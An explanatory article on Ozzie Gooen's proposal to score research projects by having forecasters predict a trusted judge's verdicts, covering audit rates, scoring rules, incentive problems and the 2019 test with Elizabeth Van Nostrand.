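# Ozzie Gooen's prediction-augmented evaluation systems for scoring research projects

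## The proposal and where it came from

A prediction-augmented evaluation system is a way to rate many things when people trust only a few raters to do it well. Forecasters predict the rating that a trusted judge would give each thing, and the judge then rates a small sample. The judge's ratings show how accurate the forecasts are, and the forecasts serve as the ratings for everything else. The name comes from Ozzie Gooen's *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, an essay he posted online on 9 November 2018. He wanted to use these systems to evaluate research papers, the expected value of projects, estimates of risk, and important actions that AI systems might take.

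Gooen is a programmer who builds tools for reasoning with uncertain numbers. According to the *About* page of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), in 2016 he founded Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges instead of single figures. In 2019, his forecasting platform, Foretold, hosted a test of the idea. That year he also founded QURI, a nonprofit that researches forecasting and writes software for it. Most of the later attempts to value research projects took place there. QURI had received somewhat more than $850,000 from two funders by June 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*.

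### One Samantha and a hundred papers

The proposal starts from a shortage of careful evaluation, which is slow work. In *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the research organisation Ought suggests five hours of thought and research for a single verdict, such as whether a politician's statement is true. At that rate, a hundred verdicts would take one person about three months of working time. Hiring more reviewers helps only if readers trust the new ones as much as the old, and readers often trust a particular person or panel.

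Gooen's example is a reviewer called Samantha, who scores research papers for quality from 1 to 10. Her procedure is long and thorough, and many people rely on her scores, but there are far more papers than she can read. So a group of forecasters gets a month to predict her scores for a list of 100 papers. For each paper, a forecaster gives a probability distribution over the possible scores, such as 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8. At the end of the month, Samantha reviews 10 of the papers in full, chosen at random. After several batches, outsiders can see how well each forecaster predicts her scores and how best to combine their forecasts into one. They can then read the combined forecast for the 90 papers she didn't review.

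The *judge* is the trusted person, panel or procedure whose verdicts the forecasters predict. Gooen calls this the "judging evaluation subprocess" because he wanted to leave room for an institution that could outlast any one reviewer. A *forecaster* is a person or program that predicts the verdict before the judge gives it. An *item* is one thing to evaluate, which Gooen calls a "measurable". An *audit* is the judge's full examination of a randomly drawn item, and its result is used to score the forecasts.

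The division of labour also lets the judge spend longer on each paper. Gooen suggests that a reviewer who now spends four hours on each paper might spend 40 on each one in the sample. The total work would be no greater, because the reviewer would have only a tenth as many papers to read. People can also test and improve the judging procedure on its own, without needing it to be practical for thousands of items.

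The forecasters predict the judge's verdict, which may differ from the truth. Gooen says that an item has meaning only relative to a particular evaluation procedure, so even a question about the size of the American economy is really about its size "according to XYZ's process". If Samantha overrates long papers, a good forecaster will overrate them too, and will earn a better record than a colleague who rates them correctly. Audits can therefore show that forecasters agree with the judge, but not whether the judge is any good.

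Owain Evans worked with Ought on predicting human judgments while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, he pointed out that many of the verdicts people want depend on preferences and have no objectively right answer to predict. Even for factual claims, the "true" labels in his own data were only the opinions of expert fact-checkers, and some of those were wrong. There is clearly no answer key for the quality of a research paper, so someone has to judge the paper before anyone can score a forecast of that judgment.

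Gooen expected two benefits and kept them apart. *Scaling* means getting usable scores for far more items than the judge could examine, and getting them sooner. *Amplification* means making the judge's own work faster or better with material that the forecasters produce. Some forecasters might learn which arguments and data Samantha cares about and write summaries for her, and she might come to trust the ones who understand her system best. Gooen saw the danger in this: forecasters who write to persuade the judge can pull her verdicts towards their own predictions. He thought scaling would matter much more than amplification, especially in early systems. (The team that ran the 2019 test used "amplification" for the method as a whole, which has caused some confusion since.)

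### Markets, platforms and ordinary forecasts

Two common ways to collect predictions from a crowd are prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event occurs. For example, a contract might pay $1 if Samantha gives a paper at least 8. If it trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at roughly 30%. On a forecasting platform, each participant instead enters a probability or a distribution, and the site combines the entries and records everyone's accuracy.

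Gooen thought a prediction market would work in theory, but he preferred forecasting platforms and named Metaculus and the Good Judgment Project as models. Metaculus suits scores because participants can forecast quantities as well as yes-or-no events. His main objection to markets was the number of questions. Traders need an incentive, and on a dull question a sponsor usually has to provide it with a subsidy. Gooen had not seen anyone subsidise markets well for even a few dozen useful quantities, and a prediction-augmented system would need thousands. Each question also takes more effort to trade on in a market than to answer on a platform, where participants can just state a probability. In a later conversation he added that American law was an obstacle and that it was hard to attract traders to important questions.

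These were impressions from 2018, and Gooen had run no comparison. Prediction markets have since grown into a popular business. Gizmodo's *Ethereum Creator Starting to Think This Whole Prediction Market Thing Might be Gambling* describes bets on the site Polymarket about military strikes, the fate of a NASA rocket and the price of cryptocurrencies over five-minute intervals. That growth weakens any claim that markets cannot handle many questions. It does less to weaken the point about subsidy, because people will bet on these subjects for their own reasons, and few people have such reasons to bet on the score of an obscure paper.

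Gooen also counted ordinary forecasting as a special case of his scheme. When a platform asks for the American GDP in 2020, the judge only has to look the figure up on Wikipedia, and the forecasts are useful because they come early. In Samantha's case, the forecasters must also reproduce a complicated analysis, which nobody will ever carry out for most items. So a good record at predicting published statistics does not show that the same people can predict a reviewer's opinion.

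Gooen listed a broad range of uses. Forecasters could estimate the marginal impact of projects, which others hoped to do with certificates of impact (tradable claims to the credit for a good deed). A scientist could publish 100 yes-or-no questions and promise to settle a random subset in ten years. Website moderators could be required to predict what a senior moderator would decide. Lower courts could be required to predict how a higher court would rule, and the higher court would rehear some of the cases. An AI system could recommend decisions to a person who challenges a few of them. Gooen offered these as possibilities and did not work out a design for any of them.

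### Earlier versions of the idea

Gooen acknowledged that much of this was not new. People had worked it out in most detail for online moderation. In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, Paul Christiano (2016) proposed "virtual moderation", in which a trusted moderator judges a limited number of comments and a machine-learning model learns from those judgments to predict the moderator's view of the rest, mainly from readers' votes. A few days later, in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, Wei Dai (2016) noted that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had suggested a similar system in 2015 that used bets instead of a model. Dai proposed combining the two. The model would set the opening odds on each comment, people could bet against it where they saw a mistake, and moderators would review the comments on which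 the predictions disagreed most.

Christiano replied with a rule for when the moderator should step in, which he had developed for settling arguments in general. If two people disagree about what a judge would conclude, and each is confident enough to bet $2 against the judge's $1, the judge can accept both bets. Whoever is wrong pays her $2, she pays the other person $1, and she keeps $1 whatever she decides. If the disagreement is strong enough for this profit to cover her time, she hears the case. Otherwise the two nearly agree on the odds, and she adopts those.

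One commenter on Dai's post doubted that any such system could work without much more checking by trusted evaluators. Christiano answered that he knew of no minimum. He said checking is necessary to show bettors how the moderator thinks and to move money from bad predictors to good ones, but neither purpose obviously requires checking a fixed share of all comments. A mathematical result from the same year gives his view some support. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) studied a manager who wants to pick out nearly all the good items from a long list with the help of raters, only some of whom are reliable. The number of items the manager must rate personally grows with 1/(βε²), regardless of the list's length, where β is the share of good items and ε is the share of bad ones the manager will tolerate in the selection. If half the items are good and the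 manager tolerates one bad item in ten, this comes to 200, before constants and logarithmic factors. However, the theorem concerns sorting good items from bad, and research evaluators usually want finer distinctions.

Buterin (2018), in *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, returned to the idea with the example of a moderator named Doug. (A DAO is an organisation that runs itself through votes and rules on a blockchain.) Users bet on whether Doug would approve a post, and the site hides posts with more money against them than for them. Doug might inspect fewer than one post in 10,000, and bettors get their stakes back on the rest. Because he could inspect any post, they have a reason to bet honestly on all of them. Buterin recommended this only for unambiguous spam and scams. For more subjective questions, he argued that a site should ask its members what they think, not what they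 expect a moderator to think. This caution applies directly to research evaluation, which is highly subjective. To answer it, Gooen has to argue that in research the judge's opinion is worth more than the crowd's. That is plausible for a reviewer like Samantha, but it has to be true of each judge the system uses.

Ought, with which Gooen had done some work, approached the problem from machine learning. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict slow, expensive judgments from quick, cheap ones. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. One consisted of numerical comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, participants judged statements by American politicians and journalists that professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact had already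 rated. A participant gave a probability within 30 seconds, could revise it over the next 90, and then had up to six more minutes, with a search engine to hand. (The numerical task allowed less time and no searching.)

The project fell short of its aim. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the team had expected. Differences between participants were hard to distinguish from noise, so the algorithms could not learn whose quick guesses to rely on. The researchers concluded that their data were poorly suited to this kind of test. A set of slides about the project, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, has a joking subtitle about how the team had cleverly spent a million dollars without getting a conference paper.

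The PolitiFact task is still relevant to Gooen's proposal because the participants were in effect predicting a judge. In a pilot that Evans reported, accuracy rose from 56% for the quickest answers to 65% for the slowest, which allowed up to nine minutes. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 52%. So untrained people with little time had some ability to predict an expert's verdict, but not much. Gooen's forecasters would have weeks and would see the judge's earlier verdicts. They would also be people, at least at first, though he expected programs to learn from their predictions later.

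The closest parallel for research itself came from the economist Robin Hanson, and Gooen says it appeared, by coincidence, a day after his own essay. Hanson (2018), in *How To Fund Prestige Science*, observes that students, journalists and funders all want to associate with prestigious scientists, and that the present ways of assigning prestige are noisy and open to politics. He proposes giving every paper a small chance of being evaluated in, say, 30 years. Historians would study each selected paper's history and rank it against others of its time. They would consider how important its topic was, how true and new its claims were, and how influential it could have been had it received more attention. Several groups might rank the same paper without knowing of one another, and the median would be its official rank.

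Traders, meanwhile, could buy and sell an asset that pays out only if the paper is selected, in proportion to some function of its rank. The price would be the current best estimate of the prestige the paper deserves, and a journal could use such prices to choose among submissions. Traders would not have to wait 30 years for their money, since they could sell earlier. Hanson had been looking for ways to pay for accurate answers about science since at least *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus* (1993), which argued for "information prizes" that would leave judges little room for bias. In a later version of the proposal, *Reforming Academic Incentives*, he puts the verdict a century away.

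Both proposals rely on a trusted judge to evaluate randomly chosen work, but Hanson's historians can see in hindsight which claims held up, while Samantha has only the paper and her own skill. She reports within weeks, so forecasters can learn from one batch before they start the next, whereas Hanson's traders would wait decades for their first correction. Hanson also proposed a check on the judges. Later historians would re-evaluate earlier ones, each of whom would have perhaps a one-in-three chance of being checked, and markets on those re-evaluations would help decide whom to hire. As a much cheaper first step, he suggested paying historians now to rank randomly chosen scientific work from 30 to 300 years ago and seeing how far separate teams agree.

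## How to run a round: audits, payments and incentives

To start a round, the organiser names the judge and writes down exactly what the forecasters are to predict. This includes the scale and the amount of work behind each verdict, since a judge may change her mind after a longer look. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a 2019 test in which forecasters predicted what a judge would conclude about claims on the Industrial Revolution after about 45 minutes of research on each.

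The organiser then lists the items, with a weight for each if some matter more than others. In 2019 the judge rated the importance of every claim from 1 to 10, and accuracy on the important ones counted for more. At this stage the hard part is writing clear questions. The companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, lists the labour this takes among the method's main challenges.

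Forecasters enter their probabilities until a deadline, and the organiser combines them into an *aggregate prediction* for each item. The 2019 team averaged everyone's final forecasts. The organiser draws the items for audit only after the deadline, because forecasters who knew the draw would neglect the other items. Outsiders should be able to check that the draw was fair. In 2019 the judge picked the claims herself with Google's random number generator, but for larger rounds the team suggested a public randomness beacon, which publishes fresh random numbers at set times. The organiser can announce in advance which future number will decide the draw, so that nobody can steer it.

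The judge examines the drawn items, ideally without seeing the forecasts. The 2019 team wanted their judge to benefit from the forecasters' research, so they gave her the sources and facts from the comments but removed the probabilities and opinions. In one comment on English law, they kept the points about the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution but cut the opening verdict that the claim was probably true. The team acknowledged that the forecasters could still influence her, since they had chosen much of the evidence she saw. After the judge finishes, the organiser pays the forecasters for their accuracy on the audited items and publishes the aggregate predictions for the rest.

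### What ten audits can show

The *audit rate* is the share of items that the judge examines. In Gooen's example it is 10%, so the judge audits 10 of 100 papers. Spending 40 hours on each audited paper takes her 400 hours, the same as spending 4 hours on all 100. The forecasters' time is additional and can easily exceed the judge's. If 20 people each spent 15 minutes on every paper, they would spend 500 hours in total.

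A small audit may not show whether the forecasts are biased. Suppose the judge audits 10 papers drawn at random from 100, and her scores average 0.4 points below the aggregate predictions. The forecasters may have been too generous, or the draw may have been unlucky. If the gaps between her scores and the predictions have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of their average (the typical size of the sampling error) is 1.5/√10, or 0.47. Because the sample is a tenth of the whole list, a standard correction multiplies this by √0.9, giving 0.45. The apparent bias is smaller than its standard error, so the organiser cannot distinguish it from zero. A 95% confidence interval runs from forecasts that are 1.4 points too high on average to 0.6 points too low.

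The judge would have to audit about 36 of the 100 papers for a bias of 0.4 to be two standard errors from zero. Five rounds with ten audits each would do about as well, provided the forecasters forecast the same way throughout. A single round can still reveal a large error, such as forecasts that average three points too high.

Even a precise average does not confirm the score of any one paper. With gaps of this size, the judge could easily give a 5 or a 9 to an unaudited paper whose forecast is 7. More audits would measure the typical gap better but would not make it smaller. Audits can also miss rare, large errors. If the forecasts are badly wrong on 5 of the 100 papers, a random audit of ten will miss all five 58% of the time. The unaudited scores are therefore good for comparing large groups of papers or drawing up a shortlist. Before rejecting a particular paper, a funder should ask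 the judge to read it.

### Paying for accuracy

A *proper scoring rule* rewards forecasts in such a way that people expect to score best by stating what they really believe. The 2019 team used the logarithmic rule, in which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the judge's actual verdict. With the forecast of 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8, the forecaster scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, if Samantha gives the paper a 7. The score is −1.20 if she gives it an 8 and −1.61 if she gives it a 6. A perfect forecast, which gives 100% to the actual verdict, scores 0. If she gives the paper a 5, to which the forecaster gave 0%, the score is minus infinity, so it is wise to leave a little probability on every option.

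Someone who holds those beliefs and states them expects an average score of −1.03. If she feigns confidence by putting 90% on the 7 and 5% on each neighbour, she expects −1.55. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat payment of $5 to everyone also counts as proper, because nobody gains by lying. But it gives nobody a reason to be accurate, so an organiser needs a *strictly* proper rule, under which only the honest forecast maximises the expected score.

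Organisers can avoid paying people to repeat earlier forecasts by paying each forecaster for the improvement on the previous forecast, S(p_t) − S(p_{t−1}), where S is the scoring rule, p_t is the new forecast and p_{t−1} is the previous one. Suppose the question is whether Samantha will give a paper at least 8. The current forecast is 25%, the next forecaster says 50%, and the organiser uses a logarithmic score and pays $20 per point. If Samantha does give at least 8, the forecaster earns 20 × ln(0.50/0.25), or $13.86. If not, the forecaster owes 20 × ln(0.75/0.50), or $8.11. If the forecaster believes the 50% estimate, the expected gain is $2.88, whereas copying the 25% would have earned nothing.

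The previous forecast's score is outside her control, so she still does best by forecasting honestly. The scheme also limits the sponsor's bill. When the organiser adds up the payments, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total is the last forecast's score minus the first's, however many people took part. If the forecasts start at 25%, the sponsor cannot owe more than $27.73 on this question. Chen and colleagues note one loophole: people who forecast more than once may profit by misleading the others and then correcting the mistake.

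In the discussion below *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a member of the team showed that this arrangement is equivalent to a prediction market run by an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at prices set by a formula. For the logarithmic rule, the formula is C = b ln(Σ e^(x_i/b)), where x_i is the number of shares sold that pay $1 if outcome i happens, and b controls how much money it takes to move the price. A buyer pays the increase in C. With b at $20, a trader who wants to move the price of "at least 8" from 25 to 50 cents must buy about 22 shares for $8.11. She makes $13.86 if she is right, since the shares pay out $21.97, and loses her $8.11 if she is wrong. These gains and losses exactly match the forecaster's payments, so Gooen could choose platforms over markets for convenience without weakening the incentives.

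These payments happen only if the judge audits the paper. At an audit rate of 10%, the forecaster's expected gain falls from $2.88 to 29 cents, and the organiser must pay $200 per point to restore it. At a rate of 1%, the organiser must pay $2,000 per point. The 2019 team, who audited 8 of their 10 claims, noted that rewards would have to rise in proportion if they added more claims than the judge could check. The prize budget therefore grows with the number of items forecast, and a low audit rate saves the judge's time but no prize money.

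It also makes the forecaster's pay depend more on chance. At $200 per point, she stands to win $139 or lose $81 on a single audited paper, and she gets nothing for the papers that aren't drawn. Something similar happened in a small experiment that Nuño Sempere ran on Foretold and described in *Predicting the Value of Small Altruistic Projects*. One of his ten forecasters earned nothing because he had not forecast any of the projects that Sempere later completed.

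### Choosing what to audit

Gooen considered two alternatives to a plain random draw. In one, the judge looks over the forecasts and challenges the most doubtful, much as a news editor skims an article and queries certain passages. She spends her time where she is most likely to correct a mistake, but her findings no longer show how accurate the forecasts are in general, because she deliberately looks for bad ones.

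The other alternative is to keep the lottery but give a higher chance of selection to items on which a more accurate forecast would be worth more. Forecasters then have a reason to work harder on those items. The organiser can still estimate the average error over the whole list by weighting each audited item's error by one divided by the item's chance of selection.

Projects can have different odds of an audit without discouraging honest forecasts, as long as the organiser fixes those odds before forecasting starts. If forecasts can change the odds, forecasters can have a reason to be dishonest. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in *decision markets*, which Robin Hanson proposed. Traders in these markets predict the result of each available option, and the decision maker picks the most promising. Only the chosen option produces a result, so only forecasts about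 that option can earn a reward.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market puts developer A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and developer B's at 80%. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because she has not improved the forecast for B. If she claims that B is hopeless, the manager hires A and the expert is rewarded for improving the forecast for A.

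Audits can also reward lying when the chance of an audit depends on the forecast. Take the forecaster who believes a paper has a 50% chance of scoring at least 8 and finds the forecast at 25%. Suppose the organiser audits 40% of the papers with forecasts above 60%, and 10% of the others. At $20 per point, she expects $2.88 from an audit if she honestly says 50%, and $2.38 if she says 61%. But saying 61% makes an audit four times as likely, which raises her expected payment from 29 cents to 95 cents.

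Dividing her payment by the chance of the audit fixes this. The chance then cancels out, and she expects $2.88 for honesty and $2.38 for the lie. Chen and colleagues proved that this works with any strictly proper rule as long as every option has some chance of being selected. If an option can never be selected, no rule can work, because forecasts about it will never affect anyone's pay. The proof assumes that experts are indifferent to risk, think only about the forecast they are making and have no other stake in the choice.

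Small chances make the remedy expensive. If a paper has one chance in a thousand of an audit, the forecaster's $13.86 becomes $13,863. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* shows that the sponsor's potential loss is unlimited if the chance can come arbitrarily close to zero, so that the rule almost always picks the favourite. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes paying experts to predict an observable stand-in for the result instead. For research papers, this might be a quick rating that every paper receives. The judge could then audit whichever papers she liked, but the forecasters would be predicting the quick rating rather than her considered verdict.

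Two other papers make the conditions easier to meet. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the selection rule as long as they trust that it could pick any option, so the organiser can keep the odds secret. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that, under further technical assumptions, even a rule with no randomness can keep people honest if they all report at once without seeing one another's answers, since nobody can then be sure what the rule will select. Reporting this way rules out paying people for improving on the previous forecast, because they would have to see that forecast.

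Most sponsors can probably avoid these complications by auditing some items at random, with equal odds, and paying forecasters only for those. The judge can also audit any other items whose forecasts she distrusts. The random audits measure the forecasters' accuracy and give them a reason to report honestly, and the judge's extra audits correct the worst errors.

None of these rules helps against people who care about the result for other reasons. If scores decide which projects go ahead, a forecaster may lie to help a project they favour, as one of Sempere's participants did.

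### Guessing, fake accounts and rivalry

Strict scoring requires people to pay when they forecast badly, and few volunteers would agree to that. A commenter on the 2019 test pointed out that participants who cannot lose money could make extreme forecasts and occasionally win a large prize. They could also open fake accounts to lower the average they were competing against.

Gooen replied that under a proper rule nobody can expect to gain from overconfidence. This is true only if forecasters lose money on bad forecasts. If the organiser waives losses in the Samantha example, the forecaster expects $6.93 from honestly saying 50% but $13.76 from saying 99%. Fake accounts become profitable too. Someone could use one account to move a forecast from 50% to 5% and another to move it back. Whatever the judge decides, one account wins and the other loses the same amount. If the organiser forgives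 the loss, that person makes $46.05 or $12.84, depending on the decision, without contributing anything.

Organisers usually pay a fixed fee from which they can deduct losses. The 2019 team paid a fee for taking part and a larger bonus for accuracy. The fee has to be big enough to cover the losses, which can be large even if the platform only accepts forecasts between 1% and 99%. At $20 per point, a single bad answer can cost a forecaster almost $92, and ten times that once the organiser has scaled the prizes up for a 10% audit rate. A fee that covers such losses would attract people who only want the fee. Sempere realised too late that his rule needed an added constant to keep payments from going below zero, and the 2019 team doubled their payments afterwards because the original scheme had been too harsh.

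Another comment was that people will guess and spend their time elsewhere if careful work earns little more than guessing. Gooen accepted that participants' real motives would never match the formula exactly, but said the scheme was still "decently aligned" compared with the alternatives. In 2019, he said, the people who earned the most were generally those who had made thoughtful forecasts. The team knew whom it had invited and could leave anyone out of the next round. For an open platform, he suggested requiring newcomers to build a good record before they could earn money. His answers rely heavily on screening, so the method looks safer with an invited group than with the general public.

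Rivalry is a problem even among honest forecasters. The 2019 team paid people for beating the aggregate prediction, so anyone who shared a useful source improved the aggregate and reduced their pay. The team thought this would waste effort, because everyone would have to find the same facts separately. It would also be awkward for colleagues who normally help one another. Several participants wrote detailed comments anyway, perhaps because they knew the judge would read them, but they did not discuss one another's reasoning.

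Sempere designed a payment rule to fix this. He started each project with his own forecast, called the prior. Half of a forecaster's reward depended on how much her forecast improved on the prior, and the other half on how much everyone else's combined forecast improved on it. He measured improvement with a quantity from information theory, but said the idea is easier to follow with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't).

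Suppose the prior is 30%, the forecaster says 60%, the others' combined forecast is 50%, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.25, so she improves on the prior by 0.33 and the others improve on it by 0.24. Her reward is half the sum, 0.285. If she shares her evidence and the others also move to 60%, her reward rises to 0.33. She still has every reason to be honest, since her own forecast affects only the half based on her own score. The weakness is that the other half rewards her for other people's work even if she does none, and the scheme halves the reward for her own.

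Sempere also paid for comments directly. The comment with the most upvotes earned $36, and each one after that earned two-thirds of the previous prize. Comments took about $100 of the $259 he paid out, more than he had expected. The 2019 team suggested measuring a comment's value without votes, by showing the comment to a random half of the forecasters and paying its author more if that half then predicted better than the other half.

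### Paying for research directly

In the longest comment on the 2019 test, a reader asked why anyone needs this system. An employer with 100 questions could instead hire ten people to research ten each, and pay them according to how good she thinks their work is. She could reward clear explanations, which a scoring rule ignores. She could also reward an employee for showing her that she is biased, whereas forecasters earn money by predicting her bias. The reader argued that judging research is usually much easier than doing it, and that an employer without time to read everything can grade a random part of it.

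The commenter also thought that forecasting would suit only a narrow range of questions. The incentives work when few people have the relevant information but the judge would find it by looking hard. A forecaster earns nothing for knowing something that the judge's audit will miss, and has no advantage over anyone else if everything relevant is easy to find.

Gooen agreed with much of this, including the point about the narrow range, and expected online forecasting to be relatively expensive in the short term. He said in its favour that forecasters can see the current aggregate, learn from one another and compete. He also expected a uniform process to be easier to improve, because it produces better statistics on everyone's accuracy than informal grading can. Another participant added that the commenter had not addressed scale or the chance for unknown young researchers to prove themselves.

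For a few dozen questions and a handful of trusted researchers, the commenter seems to be right. The employer can read their reports and get the reasoning along with the answers. The case for forecasting is better when there are thousands of items and the contributors are strangers, because the organiser can score and combine their numbers without reading their reports. The commenter asked for an explicit comparison with direct payment, which the 2019 test did not include.

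## Whether forecasters can predict a judge, and at what cost

The 2019 team compared forecasting with asking the judge herself, but not with paying researchers directly. Their judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for "epistemic spot checks", blog posts in which she researches a few of a book's claims to see how far to trust the rest. According to *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the team chose her because she had a reputation for reliable work and had published more than ten evaluations of books and papers. Forecasters could read these to learn how she thinks.

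### The test with Elizabeth Van Nostrand

Van Nostrand took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe since 1750, and added an item on the whole book's reliability. One question was about the average French wage before the Industrial Revolution, as a percentage of the British wage. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first guess, which the team called her prior.

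The judge's guesses and verdicts were usually probability distributions. After some research she might think a claim 70% likely to be true, but know that more work could change her mind. So she gave a distribution over the range from 0% to 100%, showing where she expected her estimate to be after ten more hours of research. The forecasters had to predict this whole distribution. Gooen later admitted that the difference between predicting her distribution and predicting her final estimate was confusing.

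Nineteen forecasters came from a mailing list of people interested in such experiments. The team had recruited them through other forecasting platforms and at events connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good. Some had excellent forecasting records, and others were simply good with numbers. They had a few weeks and could spend as long as they liked. The team estimated from a survey afterwards that the forecasters spent about 30 minutes per claim on average.

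Van Nostrand then drew eight of the ten claims at random and researched them for six hours in total, after reading the forecasters' evidence with their opinions removed. Afterwards, she saw all the forecasts and could revise her verdicts, but changed none. To test her consistency, she spent another three hours on each of two randomly chosen claims. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and gave her verdicts again. The team found her highly consistent. This suggests that she turns evidence into numbers reliably, but another researcher might have found different evidence.

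The team later repeated the exercise with workers from Positly, a site that recruits people for small online tasks. The workers earned about $15 an hour, and the three best could each win a $35 bonus.

### What the forecasts were worth

The first group's aggregate prediction had an average log score of about −0.5, where 0 is perfect. The crowdworkers scored about −4, and so did Van Nostrand's priors, which were three-minute guesses. The team likened a score of −0.5 to giving 70% to a yes-or-no event that then happens, and −4 to giving it about 5%. These percentages fit base-2 logarithms, but a team member gave the formula with natural logarithms, which would make them 61% and 2%.

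With only eight verdicts, however, the averages are imprecise. The team's 95% confidence intervals for the two groups' scores overlapped for most of the test.

The team estimated that an aggregate prediction from the first group cost 120% as much as asking Van Nostrand. They counted the value of the forecasters' time, including the good they might otherwise have done with it. To measure the benefit, they treated the average of her final distribution as the truth. They then compared how much the forecasts improved on her prior with how much her own research did, giving more weight to important claims. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* gives the benefit-cost ratio as 73% in one place and 72% in another. Multiplied by the cost, this implies that the forecasts provided about 87% of the benefit of her research.

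The crowdworkers' ratio was negative because they gave her final average less probability than her own prior had. One commenter objected to this way of measuring the benefit because the forecasters were asked to match a whole distribution, but the measure gives the most credit to someone who bunches all the probability around that distribution's average.

The method could still be viable at a ratio below 100%, because forecasters, unlike the judge, can work on many claims at once. The team also argued that work of 10% of the quality would be worth buying at 1% of the cost. Their cost estimate leaves out the time they spent designing and running the test, and the time the forecasters' research saved Van Nostrand, which she estimated at zero to one hour per claim.

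The number of forecasters matters more. If all 19 spent half an hour on a claim, they would spend nine and a half hours predicting the result of about 45 minutes' research. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. If everyone's forecasts cost the same, stopping after two would have cut the cost from 120% of Van Nostrand's to about 13%. Even half the benefit would then have given a benefit-to-cost ratio of more than 300%.

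The team had three possible explanations for this pattern. The person who forecast first on most of the claims was also one of the best forecasters. Later forecasters could see the current aggregate and may have stayed close to it. Or most of the gain may have come from adding uncertainty, which averaging two or three distributions does almost automatically.

The last explanation would make the result less impressive. Van Nostrand's priors scored badly partly because she was too sure, after three minutes, of what she would later think. The team noticed that averaging the forecasts with a flat distribution, which treats every answer as equally likely, would have improved them too. Some of the forecasters' advantage may therefore reflect caution rather than knowledge of economic history. Her prior averaged with a flat distribution would have been a fairer baseline, but the team did not report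 that comparison.

### Reasons for caution

The team called their work an exploration and made several decisions along the way, including adding the crowdworkers. In two smaller, earlier trials with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, the aggregate predicted the verdicts poorly. This seems at odds with the finding that two forecasts provide most of the value. Perhaps two forecasts are enough only when the forecasters are good and work hard.

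The comparison with the crowdworkers doesn't show which of these matters. The crowdworkers spent less effort than the first group, used simpler distributions, and did not know that Van Nostrand had chosen the claims and would judge them. Any of these differences could explain their poor scores, even if both groups were equally skilled.

A bigger problem is that Van Nostrand read the forecasters' evidence, which may have drawn her verdicts towards their forecasts. The team called this a possible "self-fulfilling prophecy" and considered a further test in which she would not see the comments. Showing her the comments on a random half of the claims would also have measured the effect.

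A commenter worried that forecasters might share a judge's biases. People from Van Nostrand's own circles, for instance, might share her readiness to doubt conventional wisdom, and so predict her well even where she was wrong, while outsiders would do worse. Gooen replied that he was "very nervous" about claiming to reach the truth, and hoped only to get closer to it than most other methods do. The commenter also doubted that someone who can predict a judge on one subject could predict her on another, where she draws on different knowledge. Gooen thought good forecasters would recognise this and be less confident, which would keep their forecasts calibrated but make them less useful.

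The test also provides little evidence about scaling, which was Gooen's main hope. Forecasters could expect most claims to count because the audit rate was 80%. Nobody tested whether they would work as hard on a hundred claims if the judge were going to read only five. They might not, because many applications in a list of a hundred grant applications would be dull, and the team found that forecasters cared most about whether a question was interesting, then about the payout, and least about its value to the organisers.

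Even accurate forecasts can miss what matters most. The team's example is a venture capitalist who asks a crowd to predict which start-ups she will fund. The crowd always predicts that she won't invest, and is right 99 times out of 100. But the hundredth start-up would have earned more than all the others together. If she audits ten at random, she has a 90% chance of missing it. She would do better to ask for probabilities and review the start-ups with the highest ones. A start-up at 10% would stand out if the rest were below 1%, but this method works only if the crowd sees some promise in it. The team feared that important questions are often the hardest to delegate, and research funders may well face the same problem.

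### Programs as forecasters

Much larger samples exist for a related task, predicting the results of studies. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their findings. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results available. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large.

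Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field did not help, and more confident people tended to be less accurate. Some people consistently did well across studies, so an organiser should recruit forecasters on their track record and give little weight to credentials or confidence. The organiser could also easily correct the general overestimate after a few rounds of audits. However, these forecasters were predicting measured effects, so DellaVigna and Vivalt provide no direct evidence on whether people can predict a reviewer's opinion of a study.

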